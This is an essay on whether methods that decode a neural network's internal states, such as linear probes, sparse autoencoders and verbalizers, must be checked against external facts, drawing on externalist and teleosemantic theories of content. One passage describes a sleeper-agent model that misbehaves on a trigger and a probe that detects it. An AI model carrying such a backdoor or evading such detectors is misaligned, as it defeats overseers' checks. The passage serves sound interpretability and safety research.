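# Do Methods That Decode a Model's Internal States Need Checking Against Facts Outside the Model?

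## What it means to decode an internal state

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large arithmetic program whose settings, called weights, are set by training on examples rather than by programmers. Engineers can inspect every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do. Researchers therefore build decoders, which are methods that translate numbers inside a network into claims in human terms, such as "the model represents a horse" or "the model believes it is being tested". Much of the demand for decoders comes from AI safety, because a developer who could read a system's goals and beliefs from its internals would not have to rely on what the system outputs about them.

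Claims like these are about things outside the network, such as horses. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether what is inside a thinker determines what its thoughts are about, and that debate now bears on the engineering practice of decoding. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work on the philosophy of AI, objects that much interpretability research has presupposed "a problematic internalistic and computational perspective", because it looks for content in a network's computational organisation and neglects the network's relations to its surroundings. If the objection is right, a decoder that examines only the network misses part of what determines the content of its states. How much this matters in practice depends on how decoders work.

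### Activations, layers and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word of "The horse ate hay" were one token and the model had 30 layers, reading the sentence would produce 120 activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the length of each activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at somewhere over 10,000 numbers.

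Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the activation it receives. It first adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and then the output of a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position on its own. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they often take their activations from it.

An activation of 10,000 numbers is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Early studies looked for meaning along single axes, one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers now look more often for directions, which can run at any angle to the axes. To measure how strongly an activation *h* points along a direction *w*, they multiply the matching entries and add the products, written *w* · *h*. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called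 the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

### Training a probe

The simplest decoder is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the tenth layer of an image network carries information about horses. She collects 250 photographs, looks at each, and labels it 1 if it shows a horse and 0 if it does not. She runs the photographs through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activations at layer ten. She sets aside fifty of the photographs.

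The probe is a formula that turns an activation into a probability of "horse":

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training finds the direction *w* and the offset *b*. For simplicity, suppose each activation has two numbers. A photograph of a horse gives (1.5, 0.5) and a photograph of an empty field gives (0.2, 1.0). Training starts with *w* = (0, 0) and *b* = 0, so both photographs get a probability of 0.5. For each photograph, a standard rule then adds (*y* − *p*) times the activation to *w* and (*y* − *p*) to *b*, where *y* is the researcher's label. The horse contributes 0.5 × (1.5, 0.5) = (0.75, 0.25) to *w*, and the field contributes −0.5 × (0.2, 1.0) = (−0.10, −0.50). Their sum gives *w* = (0.65, −0.25), while the two changes to *b* cancel. The probe now gives the horse a probability of 0.70 and the field 0.47. The researcher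 repeats these steps over all 200 training photographs until the fit stops improving, then tests the probe on the 50 she set aside. If its answers match her labels on 46 of them, its held-out accuracy is 92%.

Facts from outside the network enter this procedure through *y*. The activations come from the network and the update rule from algebra, but a person assigned the ones and zeros by looking at pictures. If she had swapped the two labels, the same activations would have produced *w* = (−0.65, 0.25), exactly the opposite direction. The 92% also measures agreement with her labels. Her choice of photographs matters too, though less obviously. If every photograph without a horse shows a field or a chair, she would have given the same labels when asked "is there an animal?", and training would have returned an identical probe. The probe's numbers therefore give no reason to label it "horse"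 rather than "animal".

Good labels are not always available. Chalmers points out that a probe needs the ground truth about its domain. This is easy to get in an artificial world such as the board game Othello, where the record of moves shows whether a black tile lies on a given square. It is much harder to get in realistic domains, and harder still for goals, since a researcher with no independent information about a system's goals cannot label the data.

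High probe accuracy shows that a property is decodable, meaning that someone with the right formula can recover it from the activation. It doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in neuroscience, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person then categorises it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. Researchers have developed controls for some of these problems, such as comparing a probe with one trained on random labels.

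### Decoders that supply the words later

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In symbols, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* is a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. The largest autoencoder that Anthropic researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, or features, with about 100 active at once. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding with few directions, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and propose a name for it. In the Anthropic study, Claude itself did much of that work by judging what the texts and pictures showed. Chalmers finds this use of a model's own readings as ground truth "somewhat questionable". He also notes that the best-known feature, for the Golden Gate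 Bridge, can respond to other bridges. The method therefore still relies on external facts when someone names a feature.

Verbalizers are language models that describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. One technique, Patchscopes, needs no extra training. The researcher takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, in the middle of a prompt that asks the model to describe it. LatentQA trains the verbalizer. For instance, researchers told a model to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, saved an activation, and paired it with a question about how the assistant writes and an answer that mentions self-assured victory. Thousands of such examples can teach a verbalizer to answer questions about new activations. The training answers are based on the instruction, which is a fact about the input, and on the assumption that the activation carries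 it. Barez and colleagues warn that the verbalizer may take a shortcut by reconstructing the original input and guessing a plausible description from that. Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of verbalizer, add a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

### Vehicle and content

All these decoders connect something inside a network with something that is usually outside it, and researchers often use the word "feature" for both. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential interpretability papers. One of them describes features both as things that weights connect, which are inside the network, and as the eyes and whiskers of a cat, which are in the picture. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle from the content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a direction in activation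 space, and the content is what it represents, such as the presence of a horse. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that this distinction also separates two lines of research. A study can establish that a direction is the vehicle of some content without establishing whether that content is *horse*, *animal* or *brown shape on grass*.

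An internal state may represent a concept, such as *horse*, or a proposition, such as *the horse is in the stable*. Only propositions are true or false. The difference is urgent in Chalmers's example, where the concepts *kill* and *humans* may be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition still doesn't show the system's attitude to it, because the system may believe it or have it as a goal. Decoding a state as "the model believes it is being tested" therefore involves identifying both a proposition and the model's attitude to it.

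Duede (2023) observes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that AI researchers usually use "representation" to mean any pattern of activation. In this sense, every input to every network produces representations, even pure noise. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for a state that has content and so can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a belief, which is true if the world is the way the belief represents it as being and false otherwise.

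Engineers can work with the thin sense for years without harm. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that the trouble comes in moving from the thin sense to the full one. Their example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Its proponents measured whether different networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, found that larger and better networks agree more, and suggested that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. The measurements compare patterns of activation, so they involve only the thin sense, but the conclusion requires the full one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that two models may arrange their activations in similar ways without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

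Suppose the toy probe gives a photograph of a cow at dusk a probability of 0.9 for "horse". In the thin sense, nothing has gone wrong inside the network, which produced an activation as it does for every photograph. In the full sense, something may have gone wrong, but it is not clear what. The network may have mistaken the cow for a horse, in which case the probe has correctly read a mistaken state. The network's state may represent a cow, in which case the probe is wrong. Or the state may accurately represent something broader, such as large animals in poor light, which the probe mislabels as "horse". The researcher's label is 0, so the prediction counts as the same error in the held-out score in all three cases.

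### What "validation against external facts" can mean

Checking a decoder against external facts may just mean counting how often its output matches facts about the inputs, such as whether a photograph shows a horse. The resulting score is evidence about what an activation tracks, meaning what it reliably varies with. As the cow example shows, it is less direct evidence about what the activation represents.

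Decoding a state can also mean explaining why it has the content it does, which Chalmers separates from the question of what that content is. A neuroscientist may conclude that a neuron represents edges, for example, and a philosopher may add that it does so because of its causal connections with edges. If a network's state represents horses, the explanation could be its causal links to horses, the network's training history, or the way later layers use the state. Tests on labelled photographs can show that a direction tracks horses, but deciding whether tracking horses is what makes a state represent them requires a theory of content.

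A third kind of request is to test the decoded state against what the system later does. Barez and colleagues describe such a test on a "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt placing it in the year 2024. The experimenters asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations with "yes" and with "no" as the answer, and subtracted one average from the other. They used the resulting direction to score other inputs. A random input that set off the bad behaviour ranked above a random input that did not more than 99% of the time. This is striking because the detector's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. But the experimenters thought the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the result is little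 evidence that this particular direction represents *danger*. Access to activations also does not always help with prediction. In a 2026 comparison that the survey reports, AI agents with tools for reading activations were no better at predicting how a model would behave in altered circumstances than agents with transcripts alone.

Scoring a decoder on labels and testing it on later behaviour are both ways of collecting evidence, whereas the relation that gives a state its content is part of what the evidence is meant to establish. Sunburn, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, illustrates the difference. A mark on the skin is sunburn only if the sun's radiation caused it, so what makes it sunburn lies partly outside the body. A doctor may still recognise it from the skin alone, because marks that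 look like that nearly always have that cause. Conversely, a fracture is a condition of the bone only, but a doctor may suspect one because the patient fell off a horse. So even if a state's content depends partly on things outside the model, it does not follow that every check must be external. Labels can also be useful when the content depends only on what is inside the model.

Hu and colleagues call for another kind of independent evidence when scientists hope to learn about nature by studying a model trained on scientific data. This evidence would show whether a regularity in the model also holds in the world. Since a model can represent a regularity that does not exist, the question is whether the content of a state is true, not which content the state has.

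### Externalism, internalism and the question

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines content externalism as the view that contents depend constitutively on items in the external world, including the social world. If this view is right, two internally identical systems could differ in content, as the two physically identical people do in Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment. Philosophers call content that depends on the external world in this way "wide content."

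Content internalism is the view that a system's internal states determine what it represents, or at least the kind of content that explains its behavior. Philosophers call content determined this way "narrow content", and exact duplicates must share it even if their surroundings differ.

Neural networks can be duplicated in practice. Anyone with the weights can run two copies in different places and give them the same input. Both copies will have the same activations, so a probe will return the same reading for each. An internalist must judge that reading correct for both copies or for neither, while an externalist must allow that it could be right about one and wrong about the other.

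Suppose a decoder takes an activation from a network and returns the claim that the activation represents a certain content. What justifies a researcher in asserting that claim? Must her grounds include facts from outside the network, whether about the inputs, the history and surroundings that may give the state its content, or what the system goes on to do?

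## The case that content depends on environment and community

The best-known argument for externalism concerns the word "water". Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, starts from two assumptions that he found throughout earlier philosophy. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word applies to. He argues that nothing could satisfy both assumptions.

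Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth except for the liquid in its rivers and lakes. People there call the liquid "water", but it has a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. Only a chemist could tell it from H2O, and in 1750 neither planet had the chemistry to do so. An Earth man, Oscar, and his double on Twin Earth could then have had the same thoughts, feelings and inner monologue. The argument runs as follows:

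1. When they use the word "water" in 1750, Oscar and his double are in the same psychological state.
2. Oscar's word applies to H2O and not to XYZ, while his double's word applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine what his word applies to.
4. If a word's meaning does determine what it applies to, the two men mean different things by "water".
5. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine what he means.

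Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. A critic could say that "water" in 1750 meant any clear, drinkable liquid, and that chemists later narrowed the meaning. Putnam replies that someone who explains the word by pointing at a glass means whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff their community calls "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, they withdraw the explanation. Scientists may need a long time to settle whether two samples are the same liquid, so a speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This reply relies on the fact that speakers intend to name a kind of stuff and not just a look or a taste. It is much less obvious that anything in an image network corresponds to that intention.

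Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not be physical duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, but a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, living among people who had swapped the two words, would mean beeches by it. Putnam explains this by a "division of linguistic labor". Many people buy and wear gold, but they rely on the few who can test whether a ring is really gold. Putnam thinks many words are like a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas earlier philosophers had thought of words as tools that one person can use, like a hammer.

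In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, a longer version of the argument, Putnam (1975) uses the term "methodological solipsism" for the assumption that no genuine psychological state requires anything to exist besides the person who has it. Ordinary descriptions of minds often conflict with this assumption. For example, if Ann is jealous of Bob, then Bob exists. Similarly, a decoder could not establish from activations alone that a model *knows* it is in a test, because the model can know this only if a test is under way.

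### From words to beliefs

Putnam's examples concern what words mean. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends the conclusion to what people believe. He first describes a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for example that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he gives up that belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

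Burge then keeps the man's physical history, sensations and dispositions the same, but changes his community. Doctors and dictionaries there apply the word "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments too, including the kind in the man's thigh. Burge argues that the man now has no word that means arthritis, and that it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He therefore doesn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

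The man's reaction to the doctor counts against the objection that he has a private concept in both communities, one that covers aches in joints and thighs alike. If he had been using his own concept, the doctor's remark would have given him a reason to change his vocabulary, but not his belief about his thigh. The case is therefore strongest for a thinker who accepts correction from the community.

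Burge also disagrees with Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks that contents are in the head, although facts outside it help determine which contents they are. Similarly, a sunburn is on the skin, but it is a sunburn only because the sun caused it. A researcher who accepts this view can still expect to find the internal state that carries a belief by searching a network, but the search may not settle what the belief is.

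### Names and their histories

A speaker's own information can badly fit the thing he is naming. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke attacks the theory that a speaker associates a cluster of properties with each name, and that the name refers to whichever single object has most of them. He accepts that a description sometimes fixes what a name refers to. For example, if the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he could only have meant the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. But Kripke thinks such cases are rare, and that "other principles really determine the speaker's reference".

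*Making AI Intelligible* describes his alternative in three parts. Someone introduces a name, perhaps by pointing at a baby. Other people learn the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. A speaker at the far end of this chain then refers to that person too, even if the speaker can't describe him or describes him wrongly. The intention matters because someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

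### SmartCredit

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply these ideas to an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage, SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and her bank turns her down as high risk. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons, and lets her watch the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question.

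Cappelen and Dever criticize interpretability researchers for searching for content "vertically", through the levels of an object. They compare this to looking for what makes a banknote valuable by examining its atoms, then its molecules and then its threads. A "horizontal" explanation would look at how people use banknotes, and they think that content also needs a horizontal explanation. One of their examples of vertical searching is feature visualization, which produces images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network.

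The charge fits current research less well than it fit research in 2021, when their book first appeared. Williams and colleagues, for instance, ask whether content depends on a vector's relation to inputs from the environment or to behaviour. Even a simple linear probe depends on facts about the world, because researchers use them to label its training data. Researchers more often lack a view about which external facts give a state its content.

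Kripke's theory doesn't fit SmartCredit as it stands, because the network never points at anything and has no intention to use a word as others do. Cappelen and Dever think that externalist theories are too "anthropocentric", because they include features of human life that are not essential to having content. They propose to remove these features while keeping more than the bare claim that content involves some relation to the environment. For SmartCredit, training takes the place of pointing at the baby in Kripke's theory. Human assessors had rated many past borrowers, and a training procedure adjusted SmartCredit's weights using a score that compared its outputs with those ratings. On this proposal, SmartCredit's output means *high risk* because that is the property its training scored it against.

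If the proposal is right, SmartCredit's training labels help to make its output mean *high risk*, while a probe's labels only help someone find out what a state already means. To check a decoded claim about SmartCredit, an auditor would want the bank's training records as well as some new cases.

Even with the records, the auditor might not be able to settle the matter. Suppose Pat, a programmer who labels the files, marks three people as high risk even though they repaid their loans. Was the network trained on *high risk*, the property she had in mind, or on *high risk or one of these three people*, the property her cases actually share?

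The scoring rule used in training may also affect a network's content. If SmartCredit gives a probability of 0.01 to "high risk" for someone who is high risk, its penalty is 1.96 under the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, and 2 under log-loss, which uses a logarithm. If the probability is 0.001, the Brier penalty is still just under 2, but the log-loss penalty rises to 3. Networks trained with these two rules will tend to make different mistakes, and Cappelen and Dever consider versions of their theory that would give the networks different contents.

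They suggest choosing whichever theory of content gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. What SmartCredit's output means could then depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and on what the bank does with its scores, although neither fact affects the weights.

Content that comes from training may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Cappelen and Dever describe a detector trained on photographs with and without stop signs. It may respond to a pixel property, too complicated for anyone to describe, that most of the stop-sign photographs happened to share. A little tape on a sign could then make the detector miss it. They use this example against people who would stop talking about content and simply treat the detector as a reliable instrument. But the example is also a problem for their own view. An engineer who knows from the training history that the output means *stop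 sign* still has to investigate the pixel property to learn when the detector will fail.

### Language models and the name "Peano"

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, so it has nothing like Pat's labelled files to connect it with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for the connection in the text itself. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is wrong, so knowledge of Peano can't be what separates him from the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is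 that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A model trained on the same sentence might refer to Peano for the same reason. Sceptics object that such a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings' histories connect them to their referents, whether or not the model has access to those histories. Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to communicate through a screen of text. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can write about Peano.

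If this is right, the external facts that matter for a text-trained model are mainly facts about where its words came from. The model could then refer to Peano without sensory input, even if what it has absorbed about him is false. Suppose a verbalizer describes the activation at the word "Peano" as "the mathematician who proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A researcher who looks up who fits this description and concludes that the activation represents Gödel has applied the cluster theory that Kripke rejected. On Kripke's account, the activation is about Peano, and the description reveals an error about him. She could learn this from the name in the prompt and its history, but not from the description.

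Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to prove that models belong to the relevant community. They think membership may require an implicit intention, like a small child's, to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models can have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) emphasizes this requirement, noting that Kripke himself required a speaker to intend to borrow a name's referent from other people. Ostertag makes a more basic objection in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025). He draws on work about contrastive explanation to argue that a word's history does not generally ground its reference.

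All of this concerns the words a model produces. A conclusion about activations also requires the assumption, roughly, that the state a model forms when it reads "Peano" inherits the name's referent. Burge moves from words to mental states in a similar way, but nobody doubts that his patient has beliefs.

### Whether looking inside is unnecessary

Cappelen and Dever are inconsistent about how much externalism implies. At one point they deny only that content is "uniquely" computational, which allows internal states to help determine content. By the end of the book, they claim that nobody can find content by looking at a system's internal computational structure.

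The thought experiments show only that a thinker's internal states are not sufficient to determine content. In them, the surroundings change while the internal states stay the same, and the content changes. To show that internal states are irrelevant, one would have to change them, keep the surroundings the same, and find that the content stays the same. But the content does change in such cases. Oscar is on the same planet and in the same community when he thinks about water as when he thinks about gin. Similarly, all the directions in a network share one training set and one group of users, so those facts can't explain why one direction represents horses and another represents cows. Finding out which direction responds to which animal requires looking inside the network.

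Cappelen and Dever also point out that people explain their decisions to each other without knowing anything about their brains. This works well when people are able and willing to give their reasons. But developers want decoders largely for when they can't rely on what a system outputs about itself. The SmartCredit example deals only with an output, and Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later work.

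### Identical weights in two countries

In most decoding experiments, the external facts that externalists care about are not in doubt. When a researcher concludes that a direction represents water, she is using a word she learned from the same broad community that wrote the model's training text. If the model's word refers to anything, it refers to the same thing as hers, so she doesn't need to do any chemistry to rule out XYZ.

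This can fail when different communities use one word for different things. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities because its training data are so varied, and that its reference may therefore be indeterminate. In North America, "elk" refers to a large deer, the wapiti, while in British English it refers to the animal that North Americans call a moose. Suppose a wildlife agency in Alberta and another in Sweden, which works in British English, use identical copies of a model to process reports from drivers. Each copy receives the message "Elk on the road" and computes the same activation at "elk". A probe trained on Canadian reports, with photographs to confirm the animal, gives *wapiti* a probability of 0.95 in both offices. The driver in Alberta saw a wapiti and the driver in Sweden saw a moose, but no test that uses only the network and the probe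 could reveal the difference.

Externalists could disagree about what went wrong in Sweden. Perhaps a state gets its content in training, either from the history of the text or, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière) proposes, because learning selected the state for carrying useful information. If most of the training text was North American, both copies then represent a wapiti, and the probe is right about the Swedish copy, which has misunderstood the driver. If content depends instead on the community a copy serves, the Swedish copy represents a moose and the probe is wrong.

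Cappelen and Dever suggest another possibility with an imaginary system called Lockdown, which tells users whether it is safe to go outdoors. Its output "safe" means safe in Oslo when someone runs it in Oslo, and safe in Stockholm when someone runs it there. The activation might similarly mean "whatever people here call an elk". *Wapiti* would then be the wrong label in both countries, although the mistake would do no harm in Alberta.

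When the copy first arrives in Sweden, its training history seems the best candidate, since little else connects it with either animal. After years of use, the answer is less clear. Cappelen and Dever borrow an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village and the villagers later mistake a newcomer for him. At first, their talk of "Turnip" is still about the youth, but as they learn more about the newcomer, it comes to be about the newcomer instead. A model with fixed weights doesn't accumulate information this way. Cappelen and Dever still allow that its referent could shift, because they think its users' interests help determine which source of information counts. They also ask whether a duck recognizer trained in Oslo is still about ducks when someone emails a copy to Austin, and suspect that many such questions will have no answer until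 people settle on a way of interpreting these systems.

The Swedish agency can fix its probe without waiting for an answer. Its engineers could test the probe on local reports with photographs or, as Chalmers suggests, add facts about the environment to the decoder's input. They could not have discovered the problem from the weights and activations alone. But a longer message might have mentioned a Swedish town, and the activations might then have differed enough for a decoder to pick up the local meaning. The problem is therefore most serious for short messages that contain no clue to where they came from.

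## The case that content depends on function and the possibility of error

The elk example compared two copies of a network in different countries. A similar question arises for a single network in one place when it responds to a cow the way it usually responds to horses. Most people would call this a mistake, but it is one only if the network's state represents horses and not cows. A theory of content has to explain why the state doesn't represent cows as well.

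### Representing as carrying information

Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on this kind of connection. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Dretske's definition is that a state carries the information that *p* when, under suitable background conditions, the state makes *p* certain, with a probability of 1.

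Goldstein and Levinstein think theories of this kind explain why probes matter. If a probe can detect from activations alone whether a photograph shows a cat, the activations carry information about cats. If representing something were just carrying information about it, a probe's high score on labelled photographs would be nearly enough to establish what the activations represent.

But information in Dretske's sense can't be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen's spots. If they mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, then Colleen has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has it, and thoughts are like sentences in this respect.

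Many philosophers think that something is a representation only if it can misrepresent, and Jacqueline Harding has made this a criterion for representations in language models. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The person's state has the content *cat*, but its target is a piece of paper, so the state misrepresents it. If the content included everything that can cause the state, the state could never misrepresent anything.

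Dretske made room for error by saying that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period. Training gives a network a clear learning period, but it can still leave open what a state represents. Suppose the training photographs included no cows at night, and by the end of training the state occurred only when the photograph showed a horse. Every horse also fits the wider description "a horse or a cow at night". Given the state, both descriptions had a probability of 1, so the definition alone gives no reason to prefer *horse*.

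### A horse detector that fires at cows

Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the wider description. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, presents the problem to interpretability researchers. One of its examples is a person who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse.

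Suppose a researcher shows an image network 1,000 photographs (the numbers here are invented). She records when one direction "fires", meaning that the activation points strongly along it, and counts how often the firing matches each of two labels.

| Photographs | Number | Direction fires | Matches "horse" | Matches "horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 500 | 490 | 490 | 490 |
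| Cows by day | 450 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Cows at night | 50 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 535 | 945 | 985 |

The label "horse" matches the direction's firing in 94.5% of cases, and "horse or cow at night" matches it in 98.5%. Dretske's definition also favours the wider label, because when the direction fires, the probability of a horse is 490/535, or about 0.92, while the probability of a horse or a cow at night is 1. So if the direction is a horse detector that sometimes makes mistakes, choosing the label by correlation gives the wrong content. It also counts the mistakes as correct, since the 45 cows at night that made the direction fire all fit the wider label.

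Researchers who look for a direction that fires if and only if a horse is present could therefore overlook the network's real horse direction. johnswentworth and Petersen note that this direction might seem to represent a mixture of unrelated things when the network was wrong about some photographs. As with the photograph of the cat at dusk, the decoder may be at fault instead of the network. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* notes that a sparse autoencoder's cat feature might fire on raccoons only because the autoencoder found a slightly wrong direction.

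Counting only what happens in normal conditions, as the philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977, may not settle whether the right label is "horse" or "horse or cow at night." Suppose all the horse photographs were taken in daytime, and the researcher drops the 50 photographs of cows at night. Both labels now match in the same 940 of 950 cases, or 98.9%, because the photographs that could separate them are gone.

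Fodor also objected that even if a state means *dog* in good light, this remedy doesn't explain why it still means *dog* in poor light, when foxes set it off too. Nor does requiring normal conditions rule out that the state represents one of the steps between the animal and the state. In an image network, a pattern of pixels comes between the horse and the activation even in good light, so the state might represent the pattern.

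### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987. Zebras cause thoughts of zebras, but so can cleverly painted mules. He argued that the mules do so only because zebras do, whereas zebras would cause these thoughts even if no mule ever did. This one-way relation, which he called asymmetric dependence, is supposed to make the thoughts about zebras. The direction in the illustration would represent horses if two things were true:

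- If horses did not make it fire, cows at night would not make it fire either.
- If cows at night did not make it fire, horses still would.

A researcher could look for this pattern by retraining two copies of the network. She would train one to stop firing at horses and check whether it still fires at cows at night. She would train the other to stop firing at cows at night and check whether it still fires at horses. The dissertation *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) describes Fodor's dependencies as "synchronic", meaning they hold at a single time, in contrast to Dretske's appeal to history. She would therefore not need the original training records, but she would need photographs she knows show horses and cows.

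The results might depend on how she retrains the network. Suppose she teaches the first copy to ignore horses using only photographs of horses. It may stop responding to anything with a horse-like outline, including cows at night. If she also rewards it for firing at cows at night, it may learn to separate the two animals and keep firing at the cows. Fodor's theory is about dependence between laws of nature, and it is unclear which kind of retraining, if either, corresponds to breaking one of these laws.

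### Functions that come from selection

The main alternative explains error as a kind of malfunction. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it stops. In the account that Petersen takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, it has this function because ancestral hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which explains why animals have hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function because it did not help those animals survive.

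In an early definition from the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This is too broad. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, the current through him results from his grip and also explains why the grip continues. By Wright's definition, the function of his grip would be to let electricity run through him. Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this by requiring selection. In 1991, Neander defined a part's function as, roughly, what earlier parts of its type did that helped ancestors reproduce and caused natural selection to favour that type of part.

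Theories that base content on such functions are called teleosemantic. On these theories, a state can have the function of indicating horses even when it responds to a cow. The theories sometimes differ about what a state's function is. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving objects. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the states. Snapping at an object feeds the toad only if the object is food, so on her approach the states represent food. If someone flicks a dark plastic pellet past a toad, the toad's state is correct on Neander's theory and mistaken on Millikan's.

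Selection need not involve genes. Dretske and David Papineau allow functions to come from learning, and Goldstein and Levinstein extend the idea to networks. Training keeps arrangements of weights that reduce the network's errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, while training changes each weight in a direction expected to reduce error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes set a standard of success.

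If they are right, an interpretability researcher has to study how a network was trained as well as the finished network. johnswentworth thinks she would have to find out what a direction "has been optimized for", because its present behaviour is not enough. He isn't convinced that selection is the right basis for content, but he thinks the approach at least shows that the problem of error can be tackled.

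Training could leave the illustration's direction still responding to cows at night. Suppose the training set had 10,000 photographs, including 20 of cows at night labelled "cow", and the finished network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 on these 20 and 0.9 on the rest. Under log-loss, the rule mentioned in connection with SmartCredit, each cow at night adds a penalty of 1 and each other photograph adds about 0.046, so the cows at night account for only about 4% of the total penalty. Training pushed against the mistake, but weakly enough that it could survive. The direction's function is still to indicate horses, so its responses to cows at night are errors.

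Suppose instead that a farmer trained the network as an alarm. Horses never belong in his field, and he brings his cows in at dusk, so any cow there at night has escaped. He labelled photographs of horses and of cows at night "alarm" and all others "no alarm". By coincidence, training produced the same weights. With this history, the direction is correct when it fires at a cow at night. On the 1,000 test photographs, it makes 55 errors if the network has the first history and 15 if it has the farmer's, and we can't tell from the activations which number is right.

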